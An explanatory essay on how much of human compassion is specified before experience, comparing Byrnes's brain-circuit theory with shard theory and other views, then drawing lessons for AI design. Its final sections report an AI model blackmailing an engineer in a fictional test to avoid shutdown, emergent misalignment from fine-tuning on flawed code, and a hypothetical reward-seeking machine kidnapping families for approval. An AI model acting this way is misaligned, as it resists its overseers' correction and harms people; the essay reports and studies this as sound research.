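If one approach is enough to learn from, learning is worthwhile for any animal that will have at least three chances. If learning takes 30 approaches, an animal with 50 chances will lose six points on average by learning. It would do better to avoid all strangers from birth, although in a friendly group it would miss out on 50 points.

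Lange and Sprekeler reached the same conclusion in general terms, finding that hard-wiring is best for things that are the same in every lifetime and for things that vary but would take too long to learn. Zador similarly suggests that a fruit-eating animal might have an inborn tendency to look for trees, while each individual has to learn where the fruit grows.

This reasoning gives mixed predictions about human kindness. Newborns need care at once, so crying and attention to faces are good candidates for being specified before experience. They have no urgent need to help anyone, and they have a long childhood in which to learn. But if children could discover the value of caring about others only through years of trial and error, selection might have favoured some concern for others that doesn't depend on that experience. Children probably have to learn who belongs to their group and what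 counts as help in any case, because both vary from place to place. These are only expectations, and researchers would still have to find out what children actually start with.

### Difficulties that remain

Researchers can give a partial answer to the new question, for example that a child's concern is specified with respect to praise but not with respect to being comforted. They can also answer it directly with the result of a deprivation experiment.

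This is close to Ritchie's minimal conception, and Carruthers also uses "innate" to mean "unlearned", so some critics will say it only renames "not learned". But "not learned" describes a whole trait, whereas the function can assign the reward to one input and the resulting habit to another. For example, a child who learns to comfort people because their relief is rewarding has learned the comforting but not the reward.

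The function's inputs are not fully separate, because experience can alter the training signals. Carruthers notes that people find bitter tastes unpleasant from birth but can come to enjoy them. Similarly, someone who at first comforts a friend to win praise may come to enjoy the friend's relief. The function therefore describes one stretch of development, and its outcome becomes the starting state for the next.

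Researchers can't run most of the necessary experiments on children, such as switching off a child's pleasure in other people's relief. They must instead study animals, simulations and children whose lives or brains already differ, and these children usually differ in several inputs at once.

Zing-Yang Kuo's complaint about "finished psychology" applies to the new wording as much as to "instinct". If a psychologist establishes that concern is specified before any experience of comfort, they have shown only that concern does not depend on that experience. They still have to explain how a toddler's brain picks out another person's distress from everything else the toddler sees and hears, and why that distress matters to the toddler.

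## What might be specified before experience in the human case?

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (posted 2024, last revised May 2026), by Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute, gives a detailed account of how a brain might recognise another person's distress and come to care about it. Byrnes taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem. His follow-up, *Social drives 1* (2025), applies the theory to everyday life.

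Byrnes puts more weight on training signals than on any of the other three inputs to development (starting state, learning rule and experience). Some researchers think simpler signals would be enough. Others think ordinary learning produces concern for others without any special signal, or that culture supplies much of what he attributes to genes.

### Two subsystems and the gap between them

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up over 90% of the brain's volume. Its connections start out random in their fine detail, so its output is useless at first and improves as the person learns. But Byrnes thinks the large-scale wiring of the cortex is mostly or entirely innate, meaning that it isn't learned.

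The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that do not learn from a random start. Some run the body, for example by raising goosebumps in the cold. Others send rewards and error signals to the Learning Subsystem. These signals are Byrnes's main explanation of why a squirrel's cortex learns to do what is useful for squirrels and a human's learns other things.

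Both subsystems process what the eyes see, and Byrnes thinks they have to. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands in the upper part of its view, because such a shape is often a bird coming down. Its visual cortex may eventually learn to recognise that pattern too, but nobody could predict which cells will represent it, so genes can't wire those cells to the mouse's legs in advance. Genes can instead wire up a crude detector in the brainstem, where the cells are in a predictable place.

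A crude detector is enough for a diving bird, but most of what matters socially is harder to detect. If a woman hears on the phone that her friend is in hospital, she understands the news through concepts she has learned, which her brain stores in a pattern unique to her. Her hypothalamus doesn't have these concepts. How can a built-in circuit respond to a concept that a person learns later and stores in no predictable place? Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. Saying that she learns the connection doesn't solve it, because learning requires a signal that indicates when the connection is right.

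Byrnes explains simple fears with a learned assessor, which he also calls a short-term predictor. Suppose a brainstem circuit reacts to anything that looks like a scuttling spider. Each time it does, the assessor, a small circuit in or near the amygdala, receives the current pattern of activity in the cortex and adjusts to predict the reaction. Over time it learns which patterns go with spiders. When somebody later says "there's a spider behind you", the listener thinks of a spider, the assessor predicts the reaction, and the brainstem reacts even though the listener hasn't seen one.

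Other people's feelings are harder to assess because the brainstem has no way to check them. A woman's nerves signal her own pain, but she has no nerves in her friend's hand, so an assessor for her friend's pain would have no signal to correct it.

### From a friend's pain to the wish to help

According to Byrnes, when Nina sees her friend Tom burn his hand on a pan, her reaction depends on what she learned from burning her own hand.

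Whenever Nina has been in pain, her Steering Subsystem has registered it, and her cortex has received signals about the state of her body. Her cortex has formed a concept of pain from these signals. One of her assessors has learned which patterns in her cortex go with actually being in pain. Byrnes calls this kind of assessor an "interoceptive concept finder" (interoception is the sense of one's own body). It learns only while Nina is paying attention to her own body, and the whole theory depends on this. Separately, Nina has learned that yelps, grimaces and hot pans go with pain.

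When Tom yelps, detectors in Nina's brainstem respond to a human voice and face. They set off what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which turns her attention towards Tom and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body. The parts of her cortex that represent feelings can then settle on whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about Tom. Her concept of pain becomes active, and the assessor responds as if she were in pain herself.

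This prediction is wrong, since Nina's hand is fine. An ordinary assessor would learn from the error and respond less next time, but this one doesn't learn while Nina's attention is on Tom.

Byrnes calls the result a "transient empathetic simulation", but he thinks even that name may be too grand. Seeing Tom only has to bring the idea of pain to Nina's mind. She doesn't have to imagine being him or feel anything in her own hand.

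The signal then passes through a gate that opens only during the social attention reflex, so the Steering Subsystem can treat it as somebody else's displeasure. It can use this signal because it has always had signals for pleasure and displeasure, even though it has no concept of a pan or of Tom. Byrnes infers that built-in social reactions can respond directly only to what other people seem to feel. If Nina imagines Tom looking at a saxophone, her brainstem can't use that information.

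What she feels about his pain depends on a further setting, which records whether she sees him as a friend or an enemy. For a friend, his displeasure is unpleasant to her. For an enemy, the same circuit makes it pleasant, which is why Byrnes calls it the "compassion / spite circuit". Her arousal also scales the reaction up or down, so she will respond more strongly to her boss's feelings than to a neighbour's if dealing with her boss matters more to her. He draws this as a diagram, but it comes to roughly

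reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's apparent pleasure

With invented numbers, if Tom's apparent pleasure is −8, his importance is 1 and Nina's friendliness towards him is 0.5, her reward is −4. If she saw him as an enemy, with a friendliness of −0.5, it would be +4. (Byrnes adds that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself, so simple multiplication isn't the full story.)

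Nina finds the situation unpleasant but does not yet want to help. She turns on the cold tap, Tom puts his hand under it, and as his face relaxes, her discomfort lifts. Her brain attributes the relief to the thoughts she was having just before. After enough episodes like this, the idea of Tom feeling better becomes attractive as an end in itself. Byrnes would call the built-in circuit a *drive* and Nina's wish a *desire*, meaning a learned concept that has come to seem good because reward followed it. So on his theory, the wish to help a burnt friend is learned from an innate reward.

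He calls the reward in this case "sympathy reward". The same circuit also produces "approval reward" when Tom is thinking about Nina. If he looks up at her gratefully, she responds to his pleasure while it is about her, and over many such moments she comes to want people to think well of her. *Social drives 1* argues that this second reward explains why people who relieve somebody's suffering often end up feeling better than they did before they noticed it, whereas sympathy alone would only bring them back to where they started.

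With sympathy reward, Nina could also end the unpleasantness by leaving the kitchen, persuading herself that Tom is making a fuss, or deciding that she never liked him. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, so he has to explain why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and other social drives contribute. If he is right, a toddler who had only sympathy reward might well walk away from a crying child when free to leave.

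### What neuroscientists have found and what Byrnes has guessed

The abstract of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the theory as combining many ideas that neuroscience research supports. That description is fair for several of the ideas, but much less so for how the theory combines them.

| Part of the theory | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The brainstem and hypothalamus contain built-in reactions to simple sights, sounds and smells | Good, mostly from other animals |
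| Some of these reactions are specific to members of the same species | Good for rodents, in which groups of hypothalamic cells control mating, fighting and parenting |
| Assessors in the amygdala and striatum learn to predict built-in reactions | Good in outline, though Byrnes has not pinned down the cells |
| A reflex turns attention away from one's own body when another person appears | Conjecture; he guesses that it is in the hypothalamus |
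| An assessor finds the concepts of one's own feelings and learns only at certain times | Conjecture; he lists five possible places for it and says he doesn't know |
| A friend-or-enemy setting decides whether another person's pain is unpleasant | Conjecture, though animals plainly treat friends and enemies differently |

Byrnes regards the first three rows as rock-solid and is fairly confident about the next two. He calls his specific circuits speculative and oversimplified at best. In May 2026 he rewrote the steps about attention and learning because he had found errors and muddled thinking in them.

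He cites rats as evidence that something like the circuit may be evolutionarily old, including Ben-Ami Bartal's finding that rats freed a stranger only if it came from a familiar strain. He concedes that a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding without simulating its feelings. The later experiments with a divider between the rats weaken the case further, because they suggest that rats may prefer a familiar rat's company without caring more about its distress.

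His argument against a simpler theory is better. On that theory, evolution gave people direct reactions to particular facial expressions, so they don't need to borrow concepts from their own feelings. But people who have been blind all their lives seem to have normal social intuitions, so those intuitions are unlikely to depend mainly on seeing facial expressions.

To test the theory, Byrnes would start from cells in the brainstem that detect a face, trace where they send their signals, and study each of those places. If he is right, one of them sets off the social attention reflex. Researchers should then be able to silence cells further along that pathway and produce an animal that still recognises another's distress but no longer finds it unpleasant.

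Byrnes has much less hope for psychological experiments, because he expects that he could explain the results whichever way they came out. The theory therefore gains little support from fitting everyday experience, since he built it to do so. One exception is his prediction, which he says he hasn't checked, that people with weak arousal, such as thrill-seekers, care more about being admired, relative to compassion, than other people do. A psychologist could test this with a questionnaire and a skin sensor, though Byrnes says it is not a strong prediction.

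### Turner's argument from inaccessible concepts

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, started from the same gap between genes and learned concepts and drew a more general conclusion. In 2022 he pointed out that it would be very hard to write a program in advance that could search a trained neural network and find where it represents trees. He thinks that, for much the same reason, genes cannot specify a circuit that responds whenever a person thinks about death. His other examples include thoughts about one's family, about cheating on a partner and about whether somebody has higher status. Genes can still specify reactions to sensory input, such as a detector for cute faces, because the cells of the retina are in predictable places.

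Turner used the case of people blind from birth to argue that genes probably don't locate a concept by its usual place in the brain. People's concepts may end up in roughly the same places, since everyone's brain has the same large-scale layout. But the brains of people blind from birth organise many functions differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it, and they would lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. In fact, they do have that concern. Turner first put the probability that genes had solved the problem in some such way at less than 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation with another researcher, Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%.

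He reached this view partly because of Daniel Lehrman's argument that a chick's pecking may grow out of its movements in the egg. That is an odd reason, because the argument has no bearing on whether a built-in circuit can find a learned concept.

Turner's argument rules out wiring a concept directly to a reaction, but it leaves room for indirect methods, and evolution seems to use some. Goslings follow whatever large object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, which is nearly always their mother but can be a boot. A crude detector may select what a learning circuit memorises, after which the learned circuit takes over and can recognise that particular goose. Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, thinks evolution has repeatedly solved Turner's problem this way. Byrnes's account of Nina and Tom describes another indirect method. Neither explanation requires genes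 to specify where a concept is in the brain.

### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, built a theory of human values on this argument. If genes cannot access most concepts, they reasoned, genes must influence values through something simpler. Their *shard theory* assumes that the fine wiring of the cortex starts out random, and that the brain learns both by predicting what it will sense and from reward. In this theory, genes supply fairly crude reward circuits, and a person's values develop from what happened to precede the rewards.

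A "shard" is a learned disposition that becomes active in certain situations and pushes the person towards certain choices. Suppose a boy pats his crying sister, for whatever reason, and his father hugs him. Because the hug is rewarding, whatever was going on in the boy's brain just before it becomes more likely to happen again when somebody cries. After a few years he may have one disposition to comfort his sister, another to share food with friends and a third to look after the dog. When these conflict, his choice is in effect a compromise between them, and each disposition makes him less likely to choose plans that would defeat it. By then he may comfort people even when he won't get a hug for it, and he would refuse a pill that stopped him caring.

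Shard theory is close to Byrnes's theory, and Turner has said he knows of no neuroscience on which he and Byrnes disagree. The theories differ about how much the reward circuits contain. Pope and Turner call these circuits crude. Byrnes thinks describing them might take thousands of lines of code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. He also thinks one of the circuits responds specifically to other people's feelings, whereas the boy in the shard theory example needs only to like hugs.

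Two-year-olds' arousal subsides even when a bystander helps, which seems to favour Byrnes on this point. A child who helped only because helping used to bring hugs would have no obvious reason to relax when somebody else helped. But a shard theorist can answer that by two the child has learned to like the outcome itself, so the same finding in younger children would be stronger evidence.

### Miller's objection

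In October 2022 Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised shard theory as a new version of the blank slate. He had three main complaints.

Miller thought that Turner had misunderstood how evolution works. Genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. A mutation produces a slightly different animal, and if the animal does better, the mutation spreads. Miller argued that if genes could build only what they could locate in an adult, there could be no spines, hearts or retinas either. He also complained that shard theorists ask how a motive develops but not what it is for. Biologists who asked what dangers animals faced have learned a great deal about how those animals avoid death. Some jumping spiders, for example, have extra eyes that detect predators coming from behind.

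Miller's other evidence was heritability. He cited a meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in over 14 million pairs of twins that found an average heritability of 49%, and added that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too. He argued that if genes only set up a simple reward system before birth and experience did the rest, heritability should fall as children grow up. It often rises instead, and one of his examples was prosocial behaviour, which becomes more heritable between the ages of two and seven.

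Pope was surprised to find himself on the blank-slate side. He guessed that genetic differences account for about half of the variation in people's values, and said that shard theory is about how genes have their effects, not how large those effects are. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors had no use for calculus. Genes presumably affect it by changing how well parts of the brain learn.

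Byrnes replied that he would expect rising heritability. People with similar reward circuits tend to end up living in similar ways, but they need time to find out what suits them. A girl whose temperament would make authoritarian politics appealing will not become an authoritarian in childhood if she never hears the arguments, but she is likely to come across them as an adult. He added that reward circuits can change without learning, as they do at puberty, so his theory does not confine genetic influence to the time before birth.

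These replies seem right to me. Under each of these theories, genes can cause differences between people, and measuring heritability could not reveal a compassion circuit that everybody shared.

Byrnes explains why the comparison with spines also fails. A spine forms in a predictable place from cells that are already there, whereas a child's idea of death forms in an unpredictable place in her cortex, and some children don't have one yet. Evolution can favour people who avoid dying, as Turner agreed, but he denied that it could do so by specifying a circuit that fires when, and only when, somebody thinks about death. When Turner put it this way, Miller answered that they seemed to agree on most points.

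Miller's stronger objection was that Turner was arguing from a failure of imagination. In 2022, nobody had described in any detail how a built-in circuit could respond to a friend's feelings. Two years later, Byrnes described one way it might. His proposal may be wrong, but Turner's argument gives no reason to think it is the only possibility left.

### Can empathy come free with learning?

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who has also worked in computational neuroscience, thinks empathy can begin without a special circuit. A brain that learns from reward has to learn a model that predicts reward, and any such model will generalise from familiar situations to similar ones. Because a friend's burnt hand resembles one's own, a person who has learned to dread being burnt will also feel some dread when a friend is burnt, so empathy arises as a side effect of ordinary learning.

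Byrnes agrees about the overlap, and his theory relies on it when Nina's concept of pain responds to Tom's burn. But he thinks the overlap would not last by itself, because a brain that keeps learning corrects its mistakes, and dreading somebody else's burn is a mistake. He compares this to fear of spiders. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, a person could feel better by shutting their eyes, and would soon learn not to worry about a spider behind them.

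A small calculation shows the force of this. Suppose Nina's brain predicts pain by adding up two numbers, one for "a hand is burning" and another for whose hand it is:

predicted pain = burn + mine, or burn + somebody else's

Each of her own burns causes a pain of 10. After enough of them, she has learned to assign 5 to "burn" and 5 to "mine". "Somebody else's" is still at 0 because she has learned nothing about it yet. When Tom burns himself for the first time, she predicts a pain of 5, and this prediction is the empathy that Millidge describes.

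But no pain comes. Suppose she corrects each error completely, splitting the correction equally between the two numbers involved. "Burn" falls to 2.5 and "somebody else's" to −2.5. The next time she burns herself, she expects only 7.5, so she raises "burn" to 3.75 and "mine" to 6.25. At Tom's second burn she predicts 3.75 − 2.5, or 1.25. At his third, after another burn of her own, she predicts about 0.3. She still knows that burns hurt, but Tom's have almost stopped bothering her.

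Byrnes's theory avoids this because the assessor doesn't learn while Nina attends to Tom, so its prediction stays at 5. The circuit then turns that prediction into a lasting source of real reward or punishment, which her other learning can track.

Millidge's view might still hold despite the calculation. Real concepts may not separate "mine" from "somebody else's" so neatly, in which case Nina could not unlearn her prediction about other people's injuries without damaging the one about her own. Serious injuries are also rare, so she might never see enough examples to correct herself. Or other people's pain may often lead to something that is bad for her. If Tom's burns reliably made her evening worse by 3, her prediction would settle at 3 instead of falling towards 0. She would then still find his burns unpleasant, but because she dreaded a spoiled evening, which is not what most people mean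 by concern.

Generalisation alone also doesn't explain spite. It would make Nina flinch for an enemy just as she does for Tom, so something else would have to weaken the flinch or turn it into pleasure. Millidge can explain how empathy starts with fewer mechanisms than Byrnes, but he may need some of Byrnes's additional mechanisms to explain why people withhold empathy.

### Culture as the builder

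The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that culture gives children much of the mental machinery they use to learn beliefs and customs, as well as the beliefs and customs themselves. In her view, humans start with a sociable temperament, a tendency to attend to faces and voices, and stronger versions of learning abilities that other animals also have. Children then learn to imitate and to understand other minds by dealing with other people, much as they later learn to read.

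She gives a similar explanation of how people catch each other's feelings. When a baby smiles, her mother usually smiles back, so the baby sees a smile while she is happy. After many such exchanges, seeing a smile is enough to make her feel happier. The baby needs only a mother who mirrors her and a general ability to associate things that occur together, not a built-in link between the expression and the feeling.

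This is easy to combine with Byrnes's theory. He also thinks people learn from experience to connect smiles with pleasure, and Heyes offers a good account of where a baby would get that experience. Their theories differ on the next step. Association might explain how Nina comes to feel something when Tom grimaces, but it doesn't obviously explain why she still feels it after hundreds of grimaces that did her no harm. Millidge faces the same problem. Heyes could answer that the training never stops, because people who are together are often happy or frightened at the same time.

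The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks more is unlearned. He argues that people have unlearned motives and unlearned ways of coming to like and dislike things, and that these make culture possible. This is an appealingly simple reply to Heyes, since a child who didn't care what other people do or how they feel would have no reason to pick up a culture's way of comforting people. But Heyes already grants children a sociable temperament, so the two disagree more about how many unlearned social motives there are, and how specific they are, than about whether there are any.

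Carruthers's emphasis on learning what to like also allows culture a large role. Two children with the same motives could grow up to be moved by different things, such as a cousin's hunger in one village and a stranger's embarrassment in another. The difference in how often the Ugandan and British infants helped is not evidence against him, because he does not claim that motives determine how often people act on them.

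### What would tell the theories apart

The table shows what is in place, according to each view, before a child has any experience of other people's distress. Some of the predictions are inferred from the theories and have not been published by their proponents.

| View | In place beforehand | Prediction | Observation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A reflex towards people, and a reward that depends on their apparent feelings | Certain cells in the hypothalamus or brainstem make another's distress unpleasant | Concern survives the silencing of every likely group of cells |
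| Shard theory | Crude rewards, such as touch and sweetness | Children come to care about whatever used to precede their own rewards | Concern appears where helping has never led to such a reward |
| Miller | Many specialised adaptations, some of which appear late | Concern fits the problems that ancestors faced, for example by favouring kin | Concern follows a child's history of rewards and ignores such patterns |
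| Millidge | A general way of learning to predict reward | Any learner of this kind feels some empathy, most of all for those who resemble it | The empathy fades as the learner finds that others' pain doesn't hurt it |
| Heyes | Sociability, attention to people and general learning | Infants whose parents mirror them more catch feelings more readily | Mirroring makes no difference |
| Carruthers | Social motives and ways of learning what to like | The same motives appear under very different kinds of upbringing | The motives appear only where adults train them |

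Several of these observations are feasible. Researchers could test Heyes's prediction with the kind of experiment that Dahl ran on encouragement. They would ask a random half of parents to mirror their babies' expressions more, and months later measure how the babies respond to a stranger's smile or tears. A clear effect would show that mirroring contributes to these responses, but not that it fully explains them, since Byrnes could also accept the result as evidence about how babies learn what a smile means.

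Millidge and Byrnes disagree about what repetition does. A researcher could test this by repeatedly showing young animals a companion's mild distress, with no consequences for themselves, and comparing them with animals that had seldom seen it. If the reaction is a leftover from generalisation, as Millidge proposes, it should shrink with repetition. On Byrnes's theory, the first reaction should persist. The researcher would have to measure the first fraction of a second, because Byrnes also expects animals and people to get better at looking away, so acts of helping would decline on either theory.

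Byrnes's theory is harder to distinguish from shard theory in children, because every surviving child has had hugs, food and company from people whose feelings she could see, so her own rewards have coincided with other people's pleasure since birth. An experimenter could briefly separate the two with a task in which one action visibly relieves an adult and another earns the infant a toy. But an infant old enough to do the task would already have had a year of hugs, and both theories could explain whatever she did. The cells that Byrnes hopes to trace would be better evidence, but for now researchers would have to look for them in mice.

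## What does any of this tell someone designing an AI system?

In his 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the hope that a designer could make a machine kind simply by bringing it up well, without needing to study the hypothalamus.

Yudkowsky's "Detached Lever Fallacy" takes its name from a science fiction episode he had heard about. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids and move a lever from its bridge to their own ship, which can then do the same. A real lever would be useless without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thinks people who propose to raise an AI with loving parents make the same mistake. Affection and occasional strictness help to make a child kind because the child has inherited machinery that responds to them. A system that only maximised the number of paperclips would continue to do so however lovingly it was raised.

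He thinks people overlook the brain's machinery because it never varies. All children have human brains but only some have loving parents, so people credit the parents. Twin studies can't detect the machinery's contribution either, because they measure only the sources of differences between people.

Yudkowsky's argument is interactionist, although he may look like a defender of innate kindness because he cites evolutionary psychologists and calls the blank slate a "chimera". He argues that upbringing alone doesn't make children kind, but he doesn't claim that genes alone do. Susan Oyama held that a stretch of DNA makes a difference only to a system in the right state to respond to it, and Yudkowsky holds that a hug, too, makes a difference only to such a system.

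### Fur coats and lizards

Yudkowsky argues partly from the general premise that conditional responses need more genetic complexity than unconditional ones. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that an always furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a link from the sensor to the fur. He concludes that it would be easier to program a machine to be nice whatever happens than one that becomes nice if its parents are kind.

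This works for the coat, but it assumes that the steady outcome is the simple one, which is often false. A lizard's body temperature follows its surroundings without any special machinery, while a mouse needs sensors, shivering and fur to stay at nearly the same temperature all year. Development can also hold an outcome steady, which biologists call canalization, and this can take a good deal of machinery. So whether the conditional trait or the steady one needs more genes depends on what would happen without any mechanism.

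Learning can also reduce how much the genome has to encode. Because a child learns whatever language her family speaks, her genome has to provide only the ability to learn it. It would have to encode the vocabulary too if she were to speak Finnish wherever she grew up.

A weaker claim survives these objections. A trait can easily depend on the environment, but it is harder to make it do so in a useful way. A lizard gets cold in the snow, but it doesn't grow fur to keep warm. A machine's character might well depend on how people treat it even if nobody planned this, but then affection could change it in any direction. It might learn that affectionate people are easy to fool. That is enough to defeat the plan of raising an AI "of unspecified internal source code" in a loving home. It doesn't show that unconditional niceness would be easier to build, because a machine that stays nice whatever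 happens to it needs buffering, as the mouse does.

### Raising a rock

Scott Viteri takes the other side in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, arguing that nurture matters more than nature once an AI is capable enough. He defines an AI's nature as its transistors, its architecture (the layout of its artificial neural network) and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's connections step by step to reduce its errors. Nurture is the training data and the training procedure. He doubts, for example, that the language model GPT-3 would have behaved very differently if its makers had trained another kind of network to the same accuracy.

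Viteri also makes the bolder argument that useful values should be predictable, because networks that do a job well tend to arrive at the same concepts, and values are built out of concepts. He thinks that if octopuses had invented computers, they would have ended up with reasonably human values, because they would have needed factories, trade and cooperation on a huge scale. He admits a gap in the argument, since a civilisation of paperclip makers might also cooperate very well. He also expects machines to become powerful before they become wise, and imagines one looking back with regret on the teenage years in which it killed people. Even if he is right, a designer can't wait for good values to develop on their own.

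Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that an environment is not training data until somebody specifies how to turn events into rewards or errors. For example, a rock raised by a loving family would just sit there. Viteri answered that he was talking about AIs, so Byrnes described an AI that has the same home a child would. It wanders around the house until it finds a chess set, then plays against itself for ten years and learns nothing except chess.

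Viteri imagined a system that learns by prediction. Byrnes replied that if such a system watched the family on video and the mother said "How are", it would finish her sentence, but hunger would never be its reason for saying "I'm hungry". Even if it had a hunger signal, it would soon learn to ignore the signal, which wouldn't help it predict the video. Children play with other children because they want to, and Byrnes thinks a programmer who gives a machine the same desire has built in a good deal of nature.

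Viteri agreed that the programmer must put something in, but thought that it could be quite little. That disagreement is substantive, but the rest of the argument is mostly about what to classify as nature or nurture. The chess program's training signal, one of the four inputs to development, differs from a child's. Viteri counts the signal as nurture because it belongs to the training procedure, while Byrnes counts it as nature because it comes from the programmer and not from the home. They could agree about everything the program does and still disagree about whether nature or nurture explains it.

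### Machines that learn from reward

Byrnes has thought most about machines that would learn from reward for as long as they are in use, as he believes people do throughout their lives. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he describes two kinds of learning in such a machine. One improves its model of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to fit its rewards. The longer the second kind continues, the more closely the desires fit the rewards, even where the reward isn't quite what the programmers meant. If people's approval is part of the reward, for example, the machine may discover that it can get approval by kidnapping their families.

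Most rewards that programmers write depend only on what a machine visibly does, so a machine that breaks a rule unnoticed isn't penalised. Byrnes thinks human compassion works differently. He would refuse to vaporise a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody could ever find out, because just thinking about the aliens would be unpleasant. On his theory, people don't unlearn this reaction because the circuits behind it learn only in certain situations.

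An engineer could imitate this by pausing the second kind of learning at chosen moments. But the machine would then have to apply old desires to situations they don't fit, and Byrnes says he has no elegant solution. He thinks rewards that depend on a machine's thoughts are necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. Curiosity is also a reward of this kind, and he expects it to make matters worse.

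Researchers have experimented with simpler social rewards for years. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common one, called altruism, in which an agent's reward combines its own score in a game with the average score of the group. A simple version is

reward = (1 − a) × own score + a × group average

Suppose five agents share a river. Cleaning it costs the cleaner 2 points and gives each of the five 1 point, so the cleaner nets −1, the others get 1 each, and the average is 0.6. If an agent's reward gives weight *a* to the group's average and 1 − *a* to its own score, the cleaner's reward is −1 + 1.6*a*. A selfish agent (*a* = 0) learns to leave the river dirty, while an agent with *a* above 0.625 learns to clean it, even if both have the same network, learning rule and river.

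An engineer can choose the value of *a*, or let simulated evolution choose it. Jane Wang and colleagues tried the second approach in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018). Each agent had a motivation that was added to its reward and stayed fixed while it learned to play games in which individual and collective interests conflict. The motivations evolved from one generation to the next.

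Evolutionary theory predicts that this will fail if agents meet at random, because unselfish agents lose out by helping while everyone else shares the benefits. Letting cooperators seek each other out would help, but only if they could recognise each other by reliable signals, which simulations like these don't normally contain. Wang and colleagues instead selected for motivations that made a whole group do well. Each agent began life with its motive already specified and had to learn the cooperative behaviour. The motive was still only a sensitivity to scores, which is very different from concern for anyone.

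### What human text can supply

Language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. According to an Asterisk article about Byrnes's theory, the brain learns differently in his model. Byrnes doubts that language models will scale to general intelligence, so he expects developers to turn to more brain-like designs. If he is wrong about that, his model has little bearing on AI safety, as the article concedes.

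Language models also complicate Yudkowsky's comparison. In 2008 he used the word "apple" as an example of a detached lever. A programmer could type it into a database, but the program would have none of the machinery people use to recognise and eat apples. Later language models learned a great deal about apples from text alone. As Viteri points out, GPT-4 contains many human concepts although it has never controlled a body.

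The same might happen with kindness. A woman writes a letter of condolence because her friend's grief troubles her, but a model can learn to write such letters without being troubled by anything. It only has to learn what considerate people say and do, and when. It would then have acquired the behavior without what causes it in people, much as a starling might copy a song that cowbirds can sing without copying.

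But people also write threats and fraudulent emails, and a model that predicts text well learns to write those too. Learning from text therefore lets a model imitate kind behaviour but doesn't make the model kind. Developers usually try to control whose behaviour it reproduces through further training, which often includes rewards. This makes Byrnes's contrast between the two sorts of machine less sharp in practice, and his worry about rewards applies to language models too.

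### Where does a language model's experience begin?

Developers build a language model in several stages before users interact with it. They choose an architecture and an objective, such as predicting the next word, and set the network's connections at random. They then train it on general text, which is called *pretraining*, and some developers add *midtraining* on selected documents. *Fine-tuning* on example conversations teaches the model to act as an assistant, and *reinforcement learning* then rewards it for good answers or finished tasks.

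"Before experience" could refer to any point in this sequence.

| If experience begins with ... | Already in place | Is considerate behaviour specified beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, random connections and objective | No, the network can't yet write a sentence |
| Midtraining | Also what it learned from general text | It can imitate considerate people and cruel ones |
| Fine-tuning | Also what selected documents said about AIs | Partly, because it has expectations about how an AI behaves |
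| A user's first message | Also its training as an assistant | Largely, though it may vary with the conversation |

At the start of pretraining, a language model is blanker than any baby, with nothing like Byrnes's compassion circuit, but by its first message it has been trained on more expressions of sympathy than a person could read in a lifetime. It would be a mistake to ask which is the right starting point. Pretraining resembles evolution in that it comes before the model deals with anybody, and childhood in that it consists of learning from human culture.

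Some researchers already talk this way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, examines why the company's AI model, Claude, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The paper concludes that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the model had to act by itself, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. The paper calls these expectations the "pretraining prior", which is specified before fine-tuning even though the model learned all of it.

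### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A model is "aligned" if it behaves as people intend, which overlaps with kindness but also includes things like accepting shutdown.

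The finding has held up. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a replication in which GPT-4o's score for deception rose by 23.1 percentage points. The effect is not limited to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training the same model on bad advice about any one of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, also made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

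This breadth can also help a designer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic situations. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the fields they had trained it in.

A model's state before harmful fine-tuning partly explains how it behaves afterwards. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity inside models as they read test questions before this fine-tuning, and used it to predict 20–50% of the variation in how harmless the models' answers would be afterwards. They conclude that the fine-tuning data accounts for some of the rest.

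However, behaving well and being hard to corrupt are separate properties in a model, as they are in a child. Good initial alignment does not seem to protect a model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at first tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps partly because they had more alignment to lose.

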